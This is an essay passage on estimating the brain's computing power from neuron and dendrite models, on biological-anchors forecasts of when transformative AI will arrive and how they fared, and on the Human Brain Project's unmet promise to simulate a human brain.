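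The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work, so supercomputer speeds would have to double about 21 times to match his estimate. He calculated that this would happen in 2037 if speed doubled roughly every year, in 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years. Because he expected slow progress in moving data between chips, and because his estimate was a lower bound, he thought a date after 2100 might be about right. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

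The agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks because both assume that simulating a neuron takes as much computation as running a convolutional network. Dettmers explained that a standard numerical method can also simulate how charge spreads through a neuron, less accurately but very efficiently. He chose convolution, which he described as computationally demanding, because a network built that way can learn. His figure is therefore not a lower bound on the computation a machine needs, though it may be one on the computation the brain performs under his model.

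To get from one to the other, he had to assume that machines could not achieve general intelligence with much less computation than the brain uses. He defended this by arguing that evolution had heavily optimised an organ that uses so much of the body's energy. He accepted that engineers could leave out some detail, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds, but thought it naive to expect a large reduction in computation. The argument from evolution, however, concerns energy and living tissue, and a cell may use very little energy for what it does and still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to imitate.

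The forecast about the singularity runs until 2100, and even the earliest of the three dates is a decade away. The evidence so far counts against the assumption, because language models that run on far less than 10²¹ FLOP/s can complete week-long software tasks, although such tasks are only part of what people can do. Dettmers remains sceptical, and in December 2025 he based his case on the physical reality of computation (*Why AGI Will Not Happen*).

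### How much the branches can add

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report and now runs Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites should not cost much. Much of what they do amounts to applying a nonlinear rule to the sum of some of the neuron's inputs. Because the dendrites form a tree, each input belongs to one branch, and there can't be more branching points than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear rule:

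Point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Neuron with ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Here the ten branches increase the computation by only 11 percent. Each additional branch adds 11 FLOP, so even a neuron with as many branches as inputs would need only about 11 times as much computation as the point neuron. A network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next would need much more, but a tree does not allow those connections.

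Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It counts every input at every time step, whereas his main estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs and one spike per second at each, about one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP. If the neuron has 100 branches and the computer recalculates all of them every millisecond, the branches alone take 1,100 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the synapses. For 10¹¹ neurons this is still about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. The remaining difference from 2 × 10²¹ depends on whether a branch needs more than a simple rule. Spikes that travel back through the tree complicate this question, and the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded that small networks of this kind capture what dendrites do.

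It is also doubtful whether doing a neuron's job takes as much computation as imitating it. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does. Similarly, a cell whose spikes only a large network can predict may not be able to solve the problems that network can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task within the network's abilities, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, another of the advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

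When researchers know what a neuron computes, a program can sometimes reproduce the computation without the biological details. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and the complex electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body seems to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do these operations directly, without simulating a dendrite. But researchers understand few neurons in the human cortex this well.

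### A smaller imitation of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues had said that their network was only an upper limit and that a smaller one probably existed, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents one. A convolutional network stores nothing from earlier steps, so it must reprocess a whole window of input every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries forward a few numbers, called memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer combines these memories with the new input and updates them.

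Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on data from the same simulated rat cell. The convolutional network had needed about 10 million parameters to reach the required accuracy in predicting spikes. An LSTM, an older type of network with memory, needed 266,000, and the basic ELM neuron needed 53,000. A version that adds together the inputs on each branch before passing them to the small network needed 8,104, and a smaller one with 45 branches and 15 memory units needed 5,329.

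The modelled cell was more complex than a point neuron. Accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory units, and performance fell considerably when the researchers removed the hidden layer. But the computation within a branch was close to simple addition, much as Amodei assumes in his argument. To reach the smallest model sizes, the researchers had to use their knowledge of which inputs were neighbours on the cell, and the predictions got worse when they ignored it.

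The last column below shows what these smaller models imply for the whole brain, assuming two FLOP per parameter every millisecond and 10¹¹ identical neurons. Neither Spieler and colleagues nor Carlsmith made this calculation, which is new to this report.

| Imitation of the rat cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
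| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smallest version | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimate falls by a factor of more than a thousand because the researchers chose a different model to imitate the same cell to the same standard of accuracy. The new estimate is still 10 to 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but there are reasons to go lower. Most of the brain's neurons are far simpler than a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The most common type in the cerebellum, the granule cell, has about four dendrites. If only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons needed the 8,104-parameter model, simulating them would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An even smaller model may also exist. However, the estimate could also be too low, because human dendrites are longer than a rat's, the original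 simulation may omit things that matter, and none of these figures includes the computation needed for learning. Spieler and colleagues also caution that the size of the model depends on what one accepts as a good fit.

The result also affects the loose comparison between parameters and synapses. The convolutional network used nearly 8,000 parameters for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs, while the smallest ELM neuron used about four. If other neurons also need about four per input, counting one parameter per synapse gives a total that is too low by a factor of about four. That error is smaller than the uncertainty about how many synapses the brain has.

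### More units or more complex units

Even if there is enough compute to simulate complex neurons, networks built from them might work better than networks of simple units. Segev called on engineers to replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that whether this would bring any computational advantage was an open question.

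Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested this by connecting many ELM neurons into networks. They fixed the total number of parameters P and varied how they divided it:

P = N × (kₑ + k_c)

N is the number of neurons, kₑ the number of parameters inside each one, and k_c the number each uses for its connections. If P is fixed, making neurons more complex reduces how many there can be.

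One of the two tasks was to add two spoken digits, in English or German, presented as spikes in 700 channels, roughly as the inner ear would send them. The other was to predict the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. On both tasks, the networks improved with more neurons and with more complex ones. When the number of parameters was fixed, the best networks had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity, and those with very simple neurons or very few neurons did markedly worse. On the Wikipedia text, the best arrangement at one parameter count was 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, it was 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each, so the extra parameters were best divided between adding neurons and making each one more complex.

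Spieler and colleagues explain the compromise with a formula for the useful information I that a layer of neurons carries:

I = ½ × Σ log₂(1 + s × i^(−β)), summed from i = 1 to N

Here s is the strength of a neuron's signal relative to its errors. It rises as the neuron gets more parameters, up to a ceiling. The exponent β describes how redundant the neurons are, and the larger it is, the less each additional neuron contributes. Using more complex neurons gives the sum fewer terms but a larger s. After fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured results on the Wikipedia text.

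These results favour moderately complex units, but only within one family of networks. The simplest units in the study were cut-down ELM neurons, and the main experiments did not compare the networks with a transformer of equal size on the Wikipedia text. Matching networks by parameter count is also imperfect, because networks with the same count can take very different amounts of time and memory on a graphics chip. However, the researchers found a similar best compromise when they fixed running time or FLOP instead, and preliminary experiments with transformers also showed a best compromise between the number and size of certain components.

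Connecting simple units in a way that suits the task can also make up some of the difference. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave each neuron either a random selection of inputs or one that suited the task, such as neighbouring sound frequencies for recognising spoken digits. The suitable inputs helped simple neurons most, and their advantage shrank as the neurons became more complex. On the spoken digits, it disappeared.

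For a forecaster, the most useful fact about dendrites may be that networks of simple units can imitate them. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network of ordinary artificial units that reproduced the modelled cell to within a small error. The complexity of neurons is therefore a reason to expect to need more computation, and perhaps to try different designs, but not a reason to forecast that networks of simple units will be unable to do what brains do.

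## From brain computation to a date for human-level AI

To estimate a date for human-level AI from the brain's FLOP/s, a forecaster also needs a rate of progress in computing and an assumption about what happens when computers match the brain. The older method assumes that human-level AI arrives at about the time affordable hardware reaches that level.

Suppose the brain does 10¹³ operations per second and an affordable computer does 10⁹. The computer must become 10,000 times faster, which takes about 13 doublings, or about 20 years if speed doubles every 18 months. If the true figure for the brain is a hundred times higher, closing the gap takes only about ten more years. Large errors about neurons therefore change the predicted date relatively little, but the method fails completely if nobody knows how to program the computer once it is fast enough.

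Moravec used this method in 1988 to forecast human-level AI by 2010. The blogger Scott Alexander found in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that the computing half of the forecast held up well. In 2008, computers reached the speed Moravec had projected for 2010, and his figure of 10¹³ for the brain was within a factor of 100 of the one forecasters used three decades later. But 2010 passed without human-level AI. In 2001, Kurzweil forecast it for 2023, which was 22 years ahead, as Moravec's date had been. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has long forecast about 2028, so his forecast can't be checked yet.

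Moravec did not account for training. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but her main calculation assumes that TAI would require a model on roughly the scale of a human brain.

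She started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range, and raised it to 10¹⁶ to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. She based this adjustment partly on a comparison by her adviser Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

Cotra next calculated the number of parameters. She estimated that a typical network running at human speed does between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, and she settled on a ratio of about 30. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. A larger network also needs more training examples. Based on experience with existing networks, she assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so doubling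 the parameters requires about 74 percent more examples.

How much experience counts as one example depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to many years plausible. Her biological argument for long horizons was that natural selection acted on our ancestors' ability to learn over whole lifetimes, and a transformative model might need that ability. But a model might learn to do long tasks by mastering short ones, as it might write an essay by repeatedly writing a good next sentence.

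Her formula multiplies these quantities:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP per second at human speed, H the horizon in seconds, P the number of parameters, and K a constant that she fitted to existing networks. The last two terms together give the number of examples. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, a number worked back from her result, this comes to:

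10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

Cotra used this calculation for three ranges of horizon and added three other "anchors", each a different biological quantity for estimating training compute. The weight is the probability she gave to each anchor being roughly right about the minimum compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
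| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, later raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, hours to decades per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
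| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra set the median of the lifetime anchor a thousand times higher, partly because networks need much more experience than people. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Babies may also inherit a good deal from evolution, such as a grasp of what faces look like. She still gave the anchor little weight, because she would have expected some company to have paid for the training already if so little compute were enough. The same argument about markets also led her to raise the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

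Cotra doubted the genome anchor because mice have a genome about the same size as ours. If the genome determined the cost of training, it would have cost about $2 million to train a fairly small model to pick up new video games as quickly as people do. Researchers had tried various ways to get models to learn that quickly and had not succeeded.

For evolution she treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm:

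10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected the objections to this figure. One critic thought rerunning evolution would mean simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Critics can differ by a factor of 10¹⁹ or more on this quantity, so it is a poor guide to a date, though it may still be useful as a generous upper limit.

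### From training compute to a year

The last step doesn't depend on biology. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10¹⁶, far more than anybody could pay. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of national output.

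If both halvings take 2.5 years, there are eight of each by 2040, which together divide the cost by 2¹⁶:

$10¹⁶ ÷ 65,536 ≈ $150 billion

The largest budget in 2040 would be about $180 billion, so somebody could barely afford the run. Cotra repeated the calculation for her whole range of requirements, many of them much higher than 10³³. She estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

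When Cotra released her report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were still in flux. Many people relied on them anyway. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which her report was the second most common basis for people's views on when transformative AI will arrive, after their own reasoning. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040.

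### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the whole approach in December 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because neurons and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. In a line Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He argued that brains and chips use computation just as differently as they use energy, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

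Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an anchor in watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if it started succeeding at things evolution had worked on for a long time, such as vision, as its power use approached the brain's. He thought computation met these conditions but watts did not. He added that AI seemed to have reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of computation. The insect comparison is weak. Cotra had judged AlphaStar about as impressive as a honeybee, and Alexander asked what abilities were being compared.

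Karnofsky's reply gives a good reason to measure progress in computation, since neural networks improve predictably with more of it. It gives less reason to use the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, because the evidence about how networks improve comes from training them and can't show that amount.

Karnofsky also relied on the anchors less than Yudkowsky supposed. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) describes them as a tool for informing a forecast, to be combined with other considerations. His *Forecasting transformative AI* says the method would, if anything, give dates that are too late, because researchers might find an approach that needs much less computation than training a brain-sized network by trial and error. Used this way, the brain's scale supports the fairly loose claim that, if computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will pass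 through the whole plausible range of computing requirements within the century.

Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the compute needed for a given result. He expected somebody to build human-level AI by a method that did not yet exist. If progress were only a matter of efficiency, he argued, researchers with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as DeepMind's AlphaGo, and he thought they plainly could not have.

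Christiano had some evidence from chess, which favours either hardware or new methods depending on the question. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, while modern hardware would have cut that spending by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But nobody could have reached the standard of 2015 by running the old programs on faster machines, because extra computing power eventually stops improving them. To reconcile these results, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that new methods do matter, but that researchers tend to find them once they have enough computing power to experiment with.

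### How the parts fared

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late. Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a report card that John Crox had published a year earlier. Crox compared the inputs of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's model extended Cotra's by accounting for AI speeding up AI research, and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

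Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chip prices would fall. They ignored the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the total. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, which means a developer needed only a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result.

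Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives what forecasters call effective compute. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year and it actually grew 10.7 times. The number of years needed to close a billionfold gap is then:

log(10⁹) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 16 years

log(10⁹) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 9 years

The figure of 3.6 needs some caution, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth in compute alone. Crox compared growth of about 12 times a year with 2.5 times in Davidson's model, which widens the difference further, to 8 years versus 23.

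Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate than this because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a transformative task. Alexander thinks progress was slower on the narrow test, because matching an old classifier had become easy and few savings were left to find, while many remained in the most advanced models.

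Algorithmic progress is also hard to define. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, all between about 3× and 4× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. It counts improvements made after initial training and measures how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. All these figures are far above Cotra's.

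Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once it has the correct growth rates, but in Crox's calculation the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the compute required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox made that cut because he judged that the models of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, so full automation could not be as far off as Davidson had assumed. His estimate was rough, but if it was about right, Davidson had set the compute requirement too high as well as the growth rates too low.

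It is still unclear whether Cotra's own anchors were too high. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and six years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring effective compute to roughly 10²⁹. That is between her lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which she gave a combined weight of 25 percent. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about five more years. Models have not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so nobody knows how much compute a change that large takes.

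Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example, whereas METR's time horizon is the length of task that a finished model can do. A model might therefore learn from short examples and still manage long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor supposes. Alexander considers this anchor ruled out because models can now do tasks that take people longer than seconds, but that ability is consistent with the anchor. He also finds it hard to tell whether the anchors gave sensible results because the method was good or by luck.

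Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. No new method had replaced deep learning by February 2026, and performance had mostly followed the predictable trends that Cotra relied on. But he had also argued that her date was too late, because AI would arrive early if either deep learning progressed quickly or somebody found a better method. Her date does look too late because deep learning has progressed quickly, although he had emphasised the other possibility.

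### Which inputs needed knowledge of brains

Neuroscience supplied the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which was used to estimate the size of the model. Biology more broadly supplied the lengths of a lifetime and a generation, the size of the genome, and the number of worms. The relation between parameters and training examples came from machine learning, and the rest came from trends in prices, budgets and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that forecasters with strong records in a 2022 tournament disagreed substantially with Cotra about the trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

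An error in the estimate of the brain's computation changes the forecast date. Cotra notes that a tenfold change in the model's FLOP/s changes the training compute by about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more examples. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, that moves the date by about two years. If the brain's figure were at either end of Carlsmith's main range, a hundred times higher or lower than the middle, the date would move by about four years. Even the estimates of 10²¹ FLOP/s based on complex neurons would delay it by only about 12 years, if that growth could continue.

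Algorithmic progress had a larger effect than any plausible correction to Carlsmith's range. Changing its assumed rate from 30 to 200 percent a year, with everything else unchanged, raises Cotra's total growth from 3.6 to about 8.3 times a year and shortens the 16 years in the example to 10. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that the model's spread of dates was too narrow because it used single fixed values, instead of ranges, for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Cotra had written that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

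## The promise to simulate a human brain within ten years

Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need, but the neuroscientist Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to simulate a human brain on a computer. On 22 July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that "we can do it within 10 years", and that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. In his documentary about the project, *In Silico*, Hutton (2024) recalls that every scientist he had asked before the talk thought the deepest questions about the brain might take centuries to answer.

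Markram's promise had a deadline of July 2019, but what he promised is ambiguous. He may have meant a model of all the brain's neurons and their electrical activity, or one that could also hold a conversation, as the hologram suggests. He later said he had never set out to build an artificial intelligence, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic. Neither kind of model existed in July 2019, so the forecast failed on either reading.

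Markram had been far more cautious three years before the talk. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports that in May 2006 he expected the work to "outlive all of us". By 2009 his team had simulated a small piece of rat cortex. In the talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he called this a proof of concept and said the team was now scaling up to the human brain.

### From a column of cortex to a whole brain

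Markram knew the cells of the cortex very well. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once and measure the signals between them, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. His laboratory later recorded from thousands of neurons in the cortex of young rats. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project to combine these measurements in one model on an IBM supercomputer.

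Markram (2006) described a plan to start by simulating a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, containing roughly 10,000 neurons. A program would take the recorded shapes of each type of neuron, repair the damage from preparing the tissue, and generate varied copies. It would add ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical behaviour, and adjust them until each copy fired like the recorded cells. It would then connect the copies using measurements of which types of neuron connect, how often, and where on the cell. The researchers would compare the simulated column's activity with experiments and correct the model. As computers became more powerful, they would move on to brain regions and eventually the whole brain.

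Markram rejected point neurons for this purpose because "there are always many ways to engineer a function". This is a good reason to model the brain in detail, but it also suggests that a machine might not need that detail. Markram nevertheless seemed to expect little from other designs. He suggested that learning algorithms merely let a machine acquire more if–then rules, and he expected a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge from Blue Brain.

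His plan also relied on computers getting faster. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites a 2012 article in which Markram put the requirement for a very detailed simulation at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The article assumed that available computing power doubles roughly every 18 months. In 2006 the largest version of IBM's machine could reach 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the remaining gap was:

10¹⁸ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2,800, or about 11.4 doublings

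At 18 months per doubling, this would take 17 years, until about 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, so this part of the reasoning was about right. But it did not support the 2009 promise, because even by Markram's own figure the computer would arrive several years after the deadline.

In a 2018 video, Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Reaching that would require another 38 doublings, or 58 years at the same rate. As with Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail, the date depends far more on what the simulation has to include than on exactly how fast hardware improves.

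### What Blue Brain built

*Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reported that the simulated column was running by 2008, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. To reach the brain's 86 billion neurons in ten years, the model would have had to double in size 23 times, or about once every five months. That rate is more than three times as fast as computers were improving.

Blue Brain published its first comprehensive account of its model in October 2015. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses and represented about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It had roughly tripled in size in seven years, but the human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

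Many neuroscientists objected more to the model's purpose than to its size. Markram had described it as a test bed where scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. Grace Lindsay, who studies models of the brain, told The Atlantic that such a test bed would be incredibly valuable, but that the reasoning was circular because scientists would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist who trained in physics, objected that a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body, and that a simulation of the tissue alone would leave out those functions.

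Chris Eliasmith's smaller and cruder model, Spaun, could do more. It used 2.5 million simplified neurons to do simple arithmetic and solve basic reasoning problems. The comparison is a little unfair, because Blue Brain's researchers were trying to reconstruct tissue, while Eliasmith was trying to reproduce abilities. But Spaun shows that simulated neurons can perform some mental tasks with far less detail than Blue Brain used.

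The builders of a perfect brain simulation might still not have understood how it thought, though it could have been useful as a machine. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. Carlsmith reports that the methods found interesting structure but did not give a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

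### A billion euros

In January 2013 the European Commission selected Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two "flagship" research programmes, each with an announced budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project started that October and ended in September 2023. It received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a Nature article.

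Much of the difference comes from how the Commission designed the flagships. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explain that the Commission was to provide only about half of the budget. Researchers who wanted to join were supposed to raise the other half from national governments and other sources. The comparison below of the plan and the outcome uses the yearly rates that critics of the project gave in 2014, €50 million for each half.

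| Source | Planned over ten years | Received |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | about €500 million | €406 million |
| Other sources | about €500 million | €201 million |
| Total | about €1 billion | €607 million |

About three-quarters of the shortfall was therefore money that the Commission had never agreed to pay. Press reports that the EU had awarded Markram the whole billion were wrong.

The competition also rewarded bold promises. According to Scientific American's 2015 account, a jury of 25 experts chose the winners. At least one was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. Christoph Ebell, then the project's executive director, described meetings in which somebody would ask for a more exciting description, the scientists would promise more, and everyone would start repeating the new promise. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Nature that the project might not have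 got its money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". The original grant proposal was more cautious. It offered to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", but did not promise a finished simulation by 2023. Markram, however, said in the project's first year that it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, a forecast that also failed.

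### The objections of 2014

In the spring of 2014 the project's leaders announced that they would drop its research on cognition, and the 18 scientists who led it resigned. On 7 July neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) said that many laboratories had refused to join from the start because the project's overly narrow approach created "a significant risk that it would fail to meet its goals". The signatories also criticised the management and pledged to boycott the partnering projects if the Commission did not reform the programme.

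The letter described a risk without giving a number or a date, which makes it a weak forecast, though events went the way it warned. Frégnac and Laurent were more specific about the science, pointing out that researchers had no connectome (a detailed map of the connections between neurons) to guide a simulation of this size, no common format for data collected under different conditions, and no hypotheses for the simulation to test. According to *Brainstorm* (2014), a report on the news site Science Business, the signatories thought more basic research was needed before anyone could usefully model the brain in a computer.

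The point about the connectome has held up best. Nobody had a human connectome when the project ended, and missing data still limit brain simulation more than computing power does. The complaint about formats was also correct, but the project did much to fix the problem. Frégnac and Laurent's warning that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty proved wrong, as the project's platform held more than a thousand datasets by 2024.

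The critics also helped bring about the result they had predicted. A mediation committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the three-person executive committee that Markram led. The project then restored its research on cognition and put more effort into software and databases. In 2019 Markram blamed "political resistance" for slowing the work considerably.

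That complaint is partly fair, since nobody can say exactly what the original plan would have achieved with full funding and no revolt. But it can't explain the missed deadline. Blue Brain carried on separately with about 140 people, and its later achievements were still mostly steps towards a mouse brain. The project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists an atlas of the mouse brain's cells and a mathematical method for growing the dendrites of all its neurons.

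### What the project delivered

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, is much more favourable than the press coverage. The Commission, which had funded the project, asked this panel of experts for the assessment, but the views in it are the panel's own. The panel credits the project with more than 3,000 publications and an atlas of the human brain with over 200 maps, which link the arrangement of cells to connections and function. It also praises EBRAINS, the platform that shares the project's data and tools with other researchers.

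The project's most practical result may be in epilepsy. Researchers build a model of a patient's brain from scans and recordings of seizures, then use it to estimate where the seizures start. The model uses a few equations for each brain region instead of simulating every neuron. A French trial with 356 patients was designed to test whether this improves surgery. The project also made two experimental computers with brain-like circuits, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, available to other scientists. BrainScaleS runs its artificial neurons about 10,000 times faster than real ones.

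These are substantial achievements, but they are not the simulation that Markram promised. Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the project's virtual brains cannot yet represent cognition and that linking cells to behaviour is still at an early stage. They also note that the original proposal did not mention AI. The project added it later, and the panel found this part of the work fragmented, with little direct impact on the applications foreseen in the proposal.

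Critics and admirers were partly judging different things. Frégnac, who was a member of the project, told Nature in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The panel gave more weight to tools that other researchers could use. Only the simulation matters for scoring the forecast, and the two sides hardly disagree about that.

### Faster computers and missing data

In November 2025, a team including researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It contained nearly 10 million neurons, with detailed shapes and electrical properties, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one minute of activity took about half an hour.

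The Fugaku model had about 300 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 model. If simulations kept growing at that rate, they would have as many neurons as a human brain in about 16 years, around 2041. This comparison is loose because the two models differ in their level of detail. The estimate also doesn't cover whether the neurons would have the right connections or do what a person's neurons do. The Fugaku team built its mouse cortex from general data about mouse cells and connections, so it does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain.

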